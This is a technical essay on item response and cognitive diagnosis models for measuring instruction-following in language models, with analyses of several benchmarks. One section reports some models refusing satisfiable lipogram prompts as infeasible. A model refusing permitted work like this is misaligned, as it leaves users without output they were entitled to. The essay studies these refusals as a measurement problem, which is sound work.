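With three traits, compliance can be identified without pure compliance items. Suppose math and writing require different competences, and the test attaches constraints to both kinds of task. The constrained math items determine the plane that contains compliance and math competence, and the constrained writing items do the same for compliance and writing competence. The two planes meet in a line, which is compliance. If math and writing competence are nearly the same, the planes almost coincide and the line is hard to locate, so pure items are safer.

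### Crossing tasks and constraints

Anchors fix the abilities, but they don't determine how an item's difficulty splits into a task part and a constraint part. Suppose the difficulty is the sum of a task effect $\tau_t$ and a constraint effect $\kappa_c$. A test has a poem with a word limit, of difficulty 0.2, and a physics problem with JSON output, of difficulty 1.4. The difference of 1.2 could come from the task, the constraint or any mixture of the two.

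The design matrix has one row for each item and one column for each effect. The first two rows in the table are the items from the original test, and the last two add the missing pairings.

| Item | Poem | Physics | Word limit | JSON | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poem, word limit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Physics, JSON | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Poem, JSON | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Physics, word limit | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |

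The rank of the matrix is the number of independent quantities the items can determine. In the first two rows, the poem column is identical to the word limit column, and the physics column is identical to the JSON column, so the rank of those two rows is 2. Running more language models on the same two items does not raise the rank.

All four rows together have rank 3. On the poem, JSON is 0.4 harder than the word limit. Under the word limit, physics is 0.8 harder than the poem. The rank can't reach 4, because adding 1 to both task effects and subtracting 1 from both constraint effects leaves every sum of a task effect and a constraint effect unchanged. Only differences between tasks and differences between constraints are identifiable, so the analyst has to choose a zero point, as in the Rasch model.

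Three of the pairings are enough to give rank 3, so the fourth can test whether the effects are additive. For physics with JSON, adding them gives 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.4, which matches the table. If the difficulty were 1.9, the extra 0.5 would be interference specific to that pairing.

A larger test can be drawn as a diagram with a line between each task and constraint that appear together. The rank is the number of tasks plus the number of constraints, minus the number of disconnected pieces in the diagram. If the diagram is all one piece, we can estimate all the differences, so a test with additive effects doesn't need every pairing.

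IFEval repeats its 25 constraint types over many different tasks but rarely repeats a task. If every prompt had a different task and only one constraint, the diagram would have 25 separate pieces, one for each type, and we could not separate differences between constraint types from differences between their tasks.

The analyst could still assume that each type's tasks are a random sample. This is roughly true of IFEval, since Zhou and colleagues mostly chose the constraints at random. The average difficulty of a type's items then estimates that type's effect. IFEval has 541 prompts, so each type appears at least 22 times on average. If the task effects have a standard deviation of 1, each average has a standard error of about 0.2 from the sampling of tasks.

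Prompts with two or three constraints allow a more direct comparison of the constraints, because their checks share a task. If the task makes each check harder by the same amount and the constraints don't affect each other, the difference in difficulty between the checks depends only on the constraints. These prompts also connect constraint types in the diagram.

IFEval can't show how much a particular pairing of task and constraint interferes with compliance, because it rarely repeats a pairing. It also never grades the answers themselves, so its task effects measure only how much a task hinders compliance, and a task can be hard to answer without hindering compliance. The constraint types are also broad, so an analysis by type averages over constraints as different as a 50-word limit and a 1,200-word minimum.

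Even full crossing may not be enough if an analyst wants a separate ability for each task type and each constraint type. *A General Theorem and Proof for the Identification of Composed CFA Models* describes a 1994 result by Grayson and Marsh that certain models with two groups of traits are not identifiable if their slope columns are linearly dependent. If all slopes equal 1, the task columns and the constraint columns again have the same sum, so they are dependent. The analyst can then move general ability from the constraint traits to the task traits without changing any correlation between items.

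### Conditions for cognitive diagnosis models

Gu and Xu (2017), in *The Sufficient and Necessary Condition for the Identifiability and Estimability*, of the DINA model, prove that a known Q-matrix makes the slip rates, the guess rates and the share of test takers with each skill profile identifiable exactly when it meets three conditions:

- Each skill has at least one pure item, which requires that skill and no other.
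- At least three items require each skill.
- After the analyst sets aside one pure item for each skill, the columns of the remaining matrix are all different.

The theorem assumes that every skill profile exists in the population and that having the required skills always improves the chance of success.

A test with one pure compliance item, one pure task item and one mixed item fails the second condition, because each skill appears in only two items. It has nine unknowns (six error rates and three independent profile shares), but the results provide only seven independent probabilities.

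Adding more mixed items meets the count requirement but violates the third condition. Once the two pure items are set aside, every row is (1, 1), so the two columns are identical. Mixed items separate models that have both skills from all the others, but do not distinguish among the other three profiles. Only the two pure items can do that, and their results give four equations for five unknowns.

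The next table shows two sets of values that give exactly the same distribution of results on such a test. All slip rates are 0.2, and the mixed items have the same guess rates in both sets.

| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Neither skill | 10% | 10% |
| Compliance only | 40% | 30% |
| Task competence only | 30% | 40% |
| Both skills | 20% | 20% |
| Guess rate, pure compliance item | 0.20 | 0.32 |
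| Guess rate, pure task item | 0.20 | 0.05 |

In the first set, 60% of models have the compliance skill. In the second, 50% have it, and those without it pass the compliance item by luck more often. Gu and Xu found the same problem in a simulation with ten items and 100,000 test takers, where two sets of estimates had identical likelihoods even though the guess rates on the pure items were about 0.20 and 0.20 in one set and 0.32 and 0.05 in the other.

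A second pure item of each kind solves the problem. This Q-matrix meets all three conditions:

| Item | Needs compliance | Needs task competence |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial task with a word limit | 1 | 0 |
| Hard problem with no constraints | 0 | 1 |
| Trivial task with a ban on commas | 1 | 0 |
| Second hard problem with no constraints | 0 | 1 |
| Hard problem with a word limit, one mark for both parts | 1 | 1 |

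Each skill appears in three items. Without the first two rows, the columns are (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), which differ. Two skills require at least five items. With four, each skill could appear in three items only if both non-anchor items were mixed, which would make the columns identical. A test that marks constraints and answers separately can use three pure items of each kind and no mixed items.

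These conditions concern error rates and profile shares. Reliably diagnosing an individual language model takes many more items, no matter how many other models are tested.

The analyst may also want to estimate the Q-matrix itself. In *Sufficient and Necessary Conditions for the Identifiability of the Q-matrix* (2018), Gu and Xu prove that the same three conditions are necessary and sufficient for identifying it under DINA. The data determine the matrix only up to the order of its columns, so the analyst still has to work out which column represents compliance.

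More flexible models such as G-DINA can be identified without pure items, except at some exceptional parameter values. The test must contain two separate pairs of items, with one item in each pair requiring compliance and the other requiring task competence. Items in these pairs may require both skills. Each skill must also be required by at least one item outside the pairs.

*Characterizing Identifiability in Boolean Factor Models* (Lin and Xu, 2026) shows that some Q-matrices are identifiable without pure items, even under simple "and" or "or" rules, and provides an algorithm to check a given matrix. This doesn't help a DINA model whose only skills are compliance and competence, because without pure items every item would require both. A language model with compliance alone would then have the same ideal response to each item as one with neither skill.

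The consistency theorem that Liu and colleagues cite for DINA requires pure items for every skill and models with every possible skill profile. With 28 skills, their 2,765 models can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible profiles. With two skills, competence and compliance, there are only four profiles, but the models must still include some that are competent but not compliant and some that are compliant but not competent.

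### Conditions for bifactor models

In a bifactor model, a general trait affects every item and each specific trait affects one group of items. *Identifiability of Bifactor Models* (Fang, Guo et al., 2020) gives exact identifiability conditions for binary items. At least three items in each group must depend on the group's specific trait. If there are three or more groups, at least three of them must contain an item that depends on the general trait.

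A test with only two groups of items, such as constraint checks and answers, must meet a stricter condition. Both groups must depend on the general trait, and it must be possible to split one group into two halves so that the items within each half differ in their ratio of general slope to specific slope. A group of four or more items can usually be split this way.

In a simpler version of the model, a general trait affects both the answers and the constraint checks, while a compliance trait affects only the checks. Three answers are enough to identify the general trait, and the checks' correlations with those answers then determine the checks' slopes on it. Once the general trait is accounted for, the remaining correlations among three checks determine their slopes on the compliance trait.

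All of this requires the general trait to be uncorrelated with the specific ones. Fang and colleagues prove that the bifactor model is never identifiable if those correlations are free. The reason is that, as in the test without compliance anchors, the analyst can add any multiple of the general trait to the specific compliance trait and adjust the slopes to compensate. The zero-correlation assumption defines the specific trait, so the analyst can't test it with the data.

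Fang and colleagues also consider models with several correlated main traits. Their sufficient conditions again include anchors, here at least one item per main trait that measures no other main trait. Their results for binary items apply to probit models, which use the cumulative normal curve instead of the logistic curve $\sigma$. They caution that the proofs don't carry over directly to logistic models.

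### When the traits are strongly correlated

A trait can be identifiable in theory and still be almost impossible to estimate. Suppose compliance and competence both have a standard deviation of 1 across models, and a test measures each with a standard error of 0.3, with independent errors. The true gap between the two traits then has a variance of $2(1-\rho)$, where $\rho$ is their correlation, and measurement error adds 0.18 to the variance of the measured gap.

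If $\rho$ is 0.6, real differences account for 82% of the variance in the measured gaps. Paquin and Jain found a correlation of 0.965 between abilities in STEM and in other subjects. If $\rho$ is that high, real differences account for only 28% of the variance, and most apparent cases of a model being better at constraints than at tasks would be noise.

Chen and colleagues include this effect in their error bound. Part of the bound measures how distinct the traits are, and for two standardized traits its value is about $\sqrt{1-\rho}$ in large samples. This value falls from 0.63 at a correlation of 0.6 to 0.19 at 0.965. Where this part is the limiting factor, the minimum numbers of models and items needed for the bound to hold are about 11 times as high at a correlation of 0.965 as at 0.6.

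The correlation depends on which models are tested, so including models that are much stronger in one ability than the other helps separate the two. For example, Pyatkin and colleagues trained a base model only on constraint checks, and it did far better on IFEval than on school math. A sample of only the best general-purpose models would probably include few models with such a gap.

When skills are yes-or-no, a lack of correlation between them can prevent identification. Gu and Xu analyze a DINA test with two pure items for each of two skills and no other items. The parameters are identifiable only if the skills are correlated, because the correlation provides the information that a third item would supply. In simulations with up to 100,000 test takers, the errors shrank most slowly when the skills were close to independent. With a third pure item for each skill, the parameters are identifiable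 whether or not the skills are correlated.

### Naming the trait

Anchors define a trait mathematically, and the analyst then names it. Cai and colleagues fitted four correlated traits to language models' scores on twelve benchmarks, with MATH, IFEval, HellaSwag and BBH as the anchors. IFEval is the only anchor for the trait they call instruction following, so anything besides the ability to follow instructions that affects IFEval scores, such as a formatting style that suits the checking programs, becomes part of that trait.

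Model fit can't show whether IFEval is a good anchor because, as Cai and colleagues note, restrictions like these don't change the likelihood. One anchor for each trait is just enough to remove the freedom to transform the traits, so a different set of four anchors would generally fit equally well. Cai and colleagues chose their anchors for diversity and ease of interpretation, and compared the choice with rotation methods that favor a simple pattern of slopes. Such methods can support an interpretation, but the true pattern may not be simple.

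In their results, the IFEval trait is also strongly related to TruthfulQA, a benchmark of truthful and informative answers. Compliance might raise TruthfulQA scores, or some other effect of instruction tuning might raise scores on both benchmarks.

A second anchor for the same trait would make the assumption partly testable, but only partly, because two anchors can share the same flaw. If every supposedly pure compliance item also depended on competence in the same proportion, the items would fit a single trait perfectly, but that trait would be a mixture of compliance and competence. Length limits are a plausible example, since a model needs some counting skill to meet any of them.

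Comparisons between groups of models have a similar problem. *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (2021) examines differential item functioning, in which an item favors one group over another even when their abilities are equal. Suppose one group of models was trained on IFEval's checking programs and another was not, and all slopes are 1. A compliance advantage of 0.8 for the trained group with no item bias gives the same results as an advantage of 0.3 with a bias of 0.5 in that group's favor on every item. To separate the two, the analyst must assume that some items are unbiased or that the biases follow a restricted pattern. Constraints that neither group was trained on would be the natural choice for the unbiased items.

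### A crossed test design

A test of compliance could combine 10 constraints and 20 tasks of varying difficulty in three parts.

| Part | Prompts | What the grader marks | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each constraint on three trivial tasks, such as describing a chair | 30 | Constraint | Anchor compliance |
| Each of the 20 tasks without constraints | 20 | Answer, in any readable format | Anchor competence |
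| Every task with every constraint | 200 | Constraint and answer separately | Estimate task effects, constraint effects and interference |

Lenient grading keeps compliance from affecting scores on the second part, so its items can anchor competence. The trivial tasks should need almost no knowledge, but some of their constraints should be hard enough to distinguish between the best models.

The third part provides 200 difficulties for the constraint checks. An additive model of these difficulties has 29 parameters (a constant, 19 differences between tasks and 9 differences between constraints), which leaves 171 independent comparisons for testing interference. The analyst should keep the wording of each constraint the same across tasks or vary it systematically, because otherwise wording effects would look like interference.

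The trivial tasks still anchor compliance under two kinds of interference from hard tasks. If hard tasks lower every model's log-odds of compliance by the same amount, the loss is part of the items' difficulty. If more competent models lose less, the checks on hard tasks also depend on competence, and the crossed prompts can reveal this dependence.

Compliance ability is harder to identify when the loss varies between models for reasons other than competence. Some models may keep track of constraints through long reasoning better than others that solve the same problems. The log-odds of compliance then include a loss of $\lambda_i\tau_t$, with a different $\lambda_i$ for each model. If the trivial tasks have $\tau_t = 0$, they measure only $\theta_{iC}$, so a model that complies perfectly on them could still break most constraints on olympiad problems.

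The analyst can treat $\lambda_i$ as another trait, but no item measures it alone, because every constraint check also depends on $\theta_{iC}$. By Chen and colleagues' theorem, $\lambda_i$ is therefore not identifiable if all the slopes are free. It becomes identifiable if the analyst assumes that $\theta_{iC}$ has the same slope in every check, since $\lambda_i$ is then the drop in compliance from trivial to hard tasks. Without that assumption, the analyst can still report each model's compliance at several levels of task difficulty and label the anchored trait "compliance on trivial tasks".

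## Several constraints in one response

Instruction-following prompts often contain several constraints, and a program checks each one on the same response. An analyst who treats every check as a separate item gets more data from each prompt. But the models described so far assume local independence: for a language model with given latent traits, passing one item does not change the chance of passing another. For $k$ checks on a response by model $i$, the assumption is

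$$P(Y_{i1},\dots,Y_{ik}\mid\theta_i)=\prod_{j=1}^{k}P(Y_{ij}\mid\theta_i)$$

*Item Parameter Recovery for the Two-Parameter Testlet Model with Different Estimation Methods* (2018) explains that school test questions about the same reading passage tend to correlate even among students of equal ability. Checks on one response can have even more in common. A response with six sentences instead of five fails both a check for exactly five sentences and a check for five sentences whose first letters spell "DREAM".

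*Markov Network for Modeling Local Item Dependence in Cognitively Diagnostic Classification Models* (2017) describes two kinds of dependence. Underlying dependence arises when a trait missing from the statistical model affects several items, such as a language model's knowledge of a prompt's topic. Surface dependence arises when items are very similar, such as two checks that both count sentences.

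Ignoring dependence between checks makes results look more precise than they are. If every pair of $k$ equally difficult checks has correlation $r$, their average has $1+(k-1)r$ times the variance it would have under independence. With a correlation of 0.067, twelve checks carry about as much information as seven independent ones. A multidimensional model may also fit an extra trait to checks that are correlated only because they use the same sentence count, and the analyst could mistake that trait for an ability.

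Ordinary benchmarks, where each question gets its own response, nearly satisfy local independence. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) reports Yen's Q3, the correlation between two items' residuals after an item response model has accounted for ability. Q3 averaged 0.004 on HellaSwag and 0.002 on GSM8K, and only about 1% of HellaSwag's item pairs had an adjusted Q3 above 0.20.

### Averages that look like dependence

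Under local independence, a model that meets each of $k$ constraints with probability $p$ meets all of them with probability $p^k$. Researchers often compare this prediction with the observed rate of joint success, but the comparison is misleading if $p$ is an average over models of unequal ability.

Suppose model A meets each constraint 90% of the time and model B 30% of the time, and both have independent failures. On prompts with two constraints, A meets both 81% of the time and B 9%, so the average is 45%. The average pass rate for single constraints is 60%, which predicts only 36%. The excess of 9 points is the variance of the two pass rates:

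$$E[p^2] = (E[p])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(p)$$

With eight constraints, the average joint success is 21.5%, and the prediction from the average pass rate is 1.7%.

Prompts of unequal difficulty have the same effect within a single model. If A and B were an easy and a hard prompt instead of two models, the numbers would be identical. Neither case violates local independence, because a Rasch model gives each language model its own ability and each check on each prompt its own difficulty. Local independence is violated only if the checks are still correlated after accounting for ability and difficulty.

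Without the independence assumption, individual pass rates say little about joint success. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (2026) gives the general bounds for $m$ events with probabilities $p_j$:

$$\max\Big\{0,\;1-\sum_{j=1}^{m}(1-p_j)\Big\}\;\le\;P(\text{all } m)\;\le\;\min_j p_j$$

A model that meets each of eight constraints on 95% of prompts could meet all eight on 60% to 95% of prompts. If it meets each constraint independently of the others, the figure is 66%.

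### One to twelve constraints

*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) introduced the Constraint Saturation Evaluation, a benchmark that varies the number of constraints in a prompt from 1 to 12. It has 36 constraint types, such as an exact word count, a forbidden letter or sentences in alphabetical order, and a deterministic program checks each one. Another program draws random combinations of constraints and rejects about 32% of combinations of four and 98% of combinations of twelve because no response could satisfy them. Fifteen models answered the prompts, producing 369,753 checks, including 55,645 on prompts that Vasileva deliberately made impossible.

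On the satisfiable prompts, models met about 71% of constraints when a prompt had one and 41% when it had eight. They met all eight on 5.7% of prompts. Vasileva concludes that failures are nearly independent and that joint success is therefore roughly the product of the individual pass rates.

The main evidence is the phi coefficient between failures on two constraints in the same response. Vasileva calculated it separately for each model and number of constraints, then took the median across models. Over 601 pairs of constraint types, the mean was +0.067, and 54% of pairs were within 0.05 of zero. The mean was 0.113 for pairs that depend on the same feature of the output, such as the sentences or the numbers in it, and 0.058 for other pairs. Failures on an exact sentence count and on an acrostic, which also fixes the number of sentences, had a correlation of 0.501.

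Even small correlations can have a large effect on joint success when there are many constraints. The following comparison uses the published pass rates for eight constraints.

| Calculation | All eight constraints met |
|---|---|
| Average pass rate of all models, to the eighth power | 0.08% |
| Each model's own pass rate to the eighth power, then averaged | 1.5% |
| The same, with a correlation of 0.067 between every pair of checks | 2.7% |
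| Observed | 5.7% |

The third row assumes that a model's pass rate varies between responses, following a beta distribution, but is the same for all eight checks on a response. Differences between models thus explain much of the gap between the product of averages and the observed rate, but a correlation of 0.067 does not close the gap.

Individual models also meet all of a prompt's constraints more often than independence predicts. GPT-5.5 met 85.8% of constraints on prompts with six, so if each constraint were met independently, it would meet all six on 40% of prompts. Its actual rate was at least 50%, because Vasileva reports that the rate first fell below half at seven constraints. For Claude 4.7 Opus at five constraints, independence predicts 33%, and the actual rate was also at least 50%.

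The mean phi could understate the dependence for two reasons. The median across models gives little weight to the few models whose checks often fail together. Phi also has a low maximum when pass rates differ. If a model meets one constraint 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, phi can't exceed 0.11, even if the model never meets the harder constraint without the easier one.

Vasileva also compares the observed rate of joint success with the product of the individual constraints' pass rates. For prompts with one constraint, the observed rate is 26 points higher. Dependence between constraints can't cause this gap, because these prompts have only one. The product apparently uses each constraint's pass rate averaged over prompts with up to twelve constraints, which is too low for prompts with one.

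### Shared causes of failure

Some failures affect every check on a response. The benchmark requires models to put the final answer inside answer tags and scores only the text between them. If the tags are missing, the programs check the whole response, including any reasoning the model wrote first. If the model counted the words of a draft in that reasoning, the extra text can break the word limit, the sentence count and the ban on digits at once.

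Twelve of the 15 models used the tags at least 90% of the time. The other three were Gemini 3.1 Pro (47%), Kimi K2.6 (67%) and DeepSeek V4 Pro (73%). Leaving out the tags is itself a failure to follow instructions, but if it also makes the other checks fail, one mistake can be counted as twelve.

Vasileva believes that missing tags explain why DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 22.4% both on individual constraints and on whole prompts. Weighting also contributes. A prompt with twelve constraints counts twelve times in the constraint score and once in the prompt score, so the constraint score gives more weight to the long prompts on which DeepSeek does worst. The two scores can therefore be equal even if many of its responses meet only some of the constraints.

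A limit on output length is another shared cause. When Vasileva raised the limit for Claude 4.7 Opus from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens, the model rose from tenth place to second. Timed school tests have a similar problem, since a student who runs out of time leaves all the remaining questions blank. *A Doubly Latent Space Joint Model for Local Item and Person Dependence* (2016) gives this as a source of dependence between items.

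One constraint can also determine whether a model meets others. *VCIFBench* (Xu, Wu and Chang, 2026) tests models on instructions about videos, and some instructions ask for different answers depending on what the video shows. A model that picked the wrong branch often failed the constraints that followed. These examples are better evidence of dependence than the average number of constraints broken per failed instruction, which the paper cites when it describes weaker models' failures as cascading. That average was 2.87 for InternVL3.5-8B and 1.44 for Gemini-3-Pro. But the instructions have about five constraints each, and InternVL3.5-8B meets only 46% of constraints, so independent failures would already produce an average of about 2.8.

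### Refused lipograms

A lipogram is a text that avoids a particular letter. Vasileva sorted the failures on this constraint by cause, and the next table shows the results for five of the 15 models.

| Model | Failures | Refusals | Failed attempts | Restated the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 493 | 443 | 50 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 431 | 397 | 34 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58 | 50 | 8 | 0 |
| Claude 4.7 Opus | 146 | 28 | 72 | 46 |
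| Llama 3.1 405B | 511 | 0 | 511 | 0 |

In a refusal, the model says the request is not feasible and happens to use the forbidden letter in its explanation. In the last column, the model uses the letter while restating the rule.

GPT-5.2 and Llama 3.1 405B have almost the same number of failures, so an item response model that used only these pass or fail results would give them similar ability estimates. But Llama attempted the task in all of its failures, while most of GPT-5.2's failures were refusals, so the score mixes willingness with ability. It would still be wrong to assume that GPT-5.2 could have completed all 443 prompts it refused, since it may have refused the ones it was least able to complete.

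Refusals also create dependence between the checks on a response. A two-sentence refusal will usually fail the checks for a table, a paragraph count and a list of required words, but it automatically passes a check for a forbidden word that wouldn't appear in a refusal anyway. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused about half of the satisfiable prompts they failed.

### The benchmark's item response fits

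Vasileva fitted a Rasch model with each whole prompt as one item, which avoids dependence between checks on the same response. The fit used 2,952 prompts and left out 1,131 that either every model or no model passed. The estimated abilities ranked the models in the same order as their raw scores, with a rank correlation of 1.000. Vasileva takes this to confirm that differences in item difficulty do not distort the raw scores.

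The agreement is not evidence of that. The raw score is a sufficient statistic under the Rasch model, so the two rankings must agree whenever every model answers the same prompts. Some results are missing, including 397 for Claude 4.7 Opus, so agreement is not strictly guaranteed. But Claude's score of 49.6% is at least ten points from the scores ranked next to it, and the other models are missing very few results.

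If Vasileva had used individual constraint checks as items, the Rasch abilities would have ranked models by the share of constraints they met, and the same test would have agreed perfectly with that ranking too. The two rankings differ, with Gemini 3.1 Pro eleventh by share of constraints met and third on whole prompts. Perfect agreement therefore can't show that either ranking is free of distortion.

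Vasileva compared how often models met each constraint when it was the only one in a prompt, and found no significant difference between the constraints that appear in short prompts and those that appear in long ones. Harder constraints are therefore unlikely to explain why joint success falls as the number of constraints grows. An analyst could also fit Fischer's linear logistic model to the checks, with one effect for each constraint type and another for the number of constraints in the prompt.

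The two-parameter fit did not converge. Its ability estimates ran from −15.9 to 11.1 and its difficulties from −31.9 to 25.2, even though Vasileva had penalized extreme discriminations. With 15 models, each prompt has only 15 pass-or-fail results, far too few to estimate both its difficulty and its discrimination. Vasileva acknowledges this and does not rely on the result.

### Joint success in ComplexIF

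*COMPLEXIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on longer conversations. In the part of the benchmark that programs can score, each of 1,245 tasks has one to three constraints from IFBench, spread over four to ten user turns. Only the final response is scored, and it must meet every constraint to pass. On average, models passed 33.4% of the tasks with one constraint, 20.5% of those with two and 12.5% of those with three.

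Every model did better than independence predicted, by an average of 3.0 points with two constraints and 6.0 points with three. Xu and colleagues attribute this to shared task difficulty, because some tasks make all their constraints hard to meet and failures cluster in those tasks.

Another possible explanation is how the researchers selected tasks. GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 made up to eight attempts at each task, and the researchers kept the task only if at least one attempt met every constraint. A hard constraint is more likely to pass this filter alone than with another hard one, so tasks with several constraints should have easier constraints. The pass rates fit this explanation. All 14 models met a larger share of constraints on tasks with two constraints than on tasks with one, and the average rose from 33.4% to 40.1%.

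Whether easier constraints can explain the excess depends on the baseline. Suppose half of all constraints are easy and half are hard. The tested model meets 90% of easy constraints and 10% of hard ones. The stronger model used to filter the tasks meets all easy constraints and 20% of hard ones. All failures are independent. After filtering, the results would be as follows.

| | Result |
|---|---|
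| Constraints met on one-constraint tasks | 54% |
| Constraints met on two-constraint tasks | 60% |
| Both constraints met | 33% |
| Prediction from one-constraint tasks | 29% |
| Prediction from two-constraint tasks | 36% |

Joint success is 4 points higher than predicted from tasks with one constraint and 3 points lower than predicted from tasks with two. The filter makes constraints look positively dependent under the first baseline but negatively dependent under the second. The negative dependence appears because the filter removes most pairs of hard constraints.

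Xu and colleagues describe their baseline as the fraction of "single constraints" a model satisfies, which could refer to one-constraint tasks or to individual constraints within tasks that have the same number of constraints. Their published pass rates give an average excess of 8.2 points with two constraints and 7.5 with three under the first reading. Under the second, the excess is 3.4 and 6.3 points, much closer to the reported values. The reported excess is therefore probably already adjusted for the easier mix of constraints, and the filter's bias toward easy constraints does not explain the excess that remains.

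Two other features of the data also explain little of the excess. The tasks from Claude Opus 4.6 were up to 12 points easier than those from GPT-5.4, but mixing two pools that differ by this much adds only about 0.2 points to the excess with two constraints. Empty responses fail every check, but nearly all came from the five proprietary models, and the nine open-weight models show a similar excess.

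Shared task difficulty remains a plausible explanation, but other causes would produce the same result. In some pairs, both constraints may depend on the same feature of the output. The filter also removed conflicting pairs, so the remaining pairs may be unusually compatible. To separate these causes, a researcher could run each task with each constraint alone and then with both. If the task makes both constraints hard, each will also be hard alone.

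The filter also complicates Xu and colleagues' conclusion that adding constraints does not make each one harder to meet. They base this on the share of constraints met, which stays roughly flat as constraints are added. But if larger tasks contain easier constraints, the share could stay flat even if adding constraints does make each one harder to meet. In Vasileva's benchmark, where the mix of constraints was more stable, the share fell steadily.

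### Testlet models

A testlet is a group of items that share a common stimulus, such as a reading passage. Testlet models add a shared effect for each combination of test taker and group, an approach that *Bayesian analysis of dynamic item response models in educational testing* (2013) credits to Bradlow, Wainer and Wang in 1999. For constrained prompts, the group is the set of checks on one response. The Rasch version is

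$$P(Y_{ij}=1)=\sigma(\theta_i-\beta_j+\gamma_{i,d(j)}),\qquad \gamma_{i,d}\sim N(0,\sigma_d^2)$$

Here $d(j)$ is the prompt that check $j$ belongs to, and $\gamma_{i,d}$ raises or lowers model $i$'s chance of passing each check on that prompt. The variance $\sigma_d^2$ measures how strongly the checks depend on each other. If it is 0, the formula reduces to the Rasch model.

Suppose a response has two checks whose difficulty equals the model's ability, so the model passes each one half the time. With $\sigma_d = 1$, it passes both 29% of the time, compared with 25% if the checks were independent, and the correlation between the checks is about 0.17. The mean correlation of 0.067 in Vasileva's data corresponds to a $\sigma_d$ of about 0.55 for checks like these.

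*Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) fits such a model to language models that grade students' answers, treating the answers to each exam question as a testlet. Each question's testlet effects average to zero across graders, so a question that is hard for every grader raises the item difficulties instead. With the same convention in ComplexIF, a task that is hard for all 14 models would raise $\beta_j$, while a task that is unusually hard for one model would lower that model's $\gamma_{i,d}$.

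The testlet model is a special case of the bifactor model, with one specific trait for each prompt. Analysts can also add testlet effects to a cognitive diagnosis model, and *Using JAGS for Bayesian Cognitive Diagnosis Modeling* (2017) gives code for a DINA version.

A single run of each prompt isn't enough to tell whether $\gamma_{i,d}$ reflects lasting trouble with the prompt or one unlucky response. Vasileva's retry experiment suggests that much of the trouble is lasting. Giving three models five attempts at each prompt raised joint success by at most 22 to 24 points, whereas it would have risen by 51 to 54 points if the attempts were independent. Part of this shortfall comes from prompts that are hard for every model, and that difficulty belongs in $\beta_j$ rather than $\gamma_{i,d}$.

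A single effect per response is also too simple if the dependence comes mainly from checks that use the same feature. An analyst could instead define one testlet for the sentence-based checks on a response and another for the number-based checks. Neither version fits missing tags well, because missing tags cause abrupt failure on most checks rather than a normally distributed shift.

### Response trees

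Response-tree models, or IRTrees, represent a result as a sequence of yes-or-no steps. As *A Taxonomy of Polytomous Item Response Models* (2020) explains, most of them give the test taker a separate trait for each step. For a lipogram, the first step is whether the model attempts the task, and the second is whether an attempt meets the constraint:

$$P(\text{constraint met})=\sigma(\theta_{iW}-b_{jW})\;\sigma(\theta_{iC}-b_{jC})$$

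The trait $\theta_{iW}$ is the model's willingness to attempt such prompts, and $\theta_{iC}$ is its compliance ability when it does. The formula is the same as in the conjunctive model, but here the analyst can observe the outcome of the first step. Each response becomes two results, known as pseudo-items.

| Response | Attempted | Constraint met |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0 | missing |
| Failed attempt | 1 | 0 |
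| Successful attempt | 1 | 1 |

Suppose one model attempts 30% of lipograms and succeeds on 90% of its attempts, while another attempts all of them and succeeds on 27%. Both meet the constraint 27% of the time. The tree gives the first model low willingness and high compliance ability, and the second high willingness and low compliance ability. Software for multidimensional item response models can estimate both traits, as *fIRTree* (2021) notes.

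*Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (2025) applies a similar two-stage approach to language models' answers to political statements. A two-parameter model first estimates the tendency to avoid answering, and a second model analyzes how far the given answers agree or disagree with each statement. *Psychometric Analysis of Forensic Examiner Behavior* (2019) models fingerprint examiners' decisions as a tree. The second step is the examiner's judgment of whether a pair of prints has enough information to continue. The tree lets the traits at different steps correlate, which would also make sense for willingness and compliance.

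Correlated traits don't fully correct for selective refusal. If GPT-5.2 refuses the lipograms it would have failed, the ones it attempts are easier for it than for other models, and the tree overestimates its compliance ability. A researcher could check this by telling GPT-5.2 that every prompt has a solution and asking it to retry the ones it refused.

A tree could also treat answer tags as a separate step before the constraint checks. A response without tags would then count as one formatting failure, and the evaluator would either mark the other checks as missing or rerun them on an answer extracted by hand. Marking them as missing carries the same risk of selection bias, because models may omit the tags more often when a prompt is hard and their reasoning is long.

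## Evidence for a separate instruction-following dimension in leaderboard data

Dependence between checks is less of a concern when each benchmark contributes only one score per language model, as on public leaderboards. Researchers have used leaderboard data to study whether IFEval scores vary partly independently of scores on mathematics, science and reasoning benchmarks.

Studies of leaderboard data mainly use factor analysis, which explains the correlations between benchmark scores by a few unobserved factors. Each factor is a latent trait, like ability in an IRT model, but it is estimated from benchmark totals instead of passes and failures on single items. If one factor mostly affected IFEval scores and had little effect on other benchmarks, that would be consistent with a distinct compliance ability, though other causes could produce the same pattern.

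### What benchmark totals can show

Federiakin (2025), in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, explains why analysts of leaderboards work with totals. An item-level model needs at least one parameter for every question, and the benchmarks contain more questions than there are language models to estimate the parameters from. Averaging the questions within each benchmark leaves only a handful of columns. For a single factor, the formula is

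$$\log\frac{U_{ip}}{1-U_{ip}} = \mu_p + \lambda_p\,\theta_i + \omega_{ip}$$

Here $U_{ip}$ is the score of language model $i$ on benchmark $p$, as a share between 0 and 1, and $\theta_i$ is the model's general ability. The loading $\lambda_p$ is how strongly the benchmark depends on that ability, $\mu_p$ is the benchmark's easiness, and $\omega_{ip}$ is the residual.

The formula resembles the two-parameter model with a whole benchmark in place of an item, so all of IFEval gets one easiness value. In Federiakin's fit to 1,543 models, that value is −0.40, which means a model of average ability scores about 40%. It combines the difficulty of IFEval's tasks with the difficulty of its constraints.

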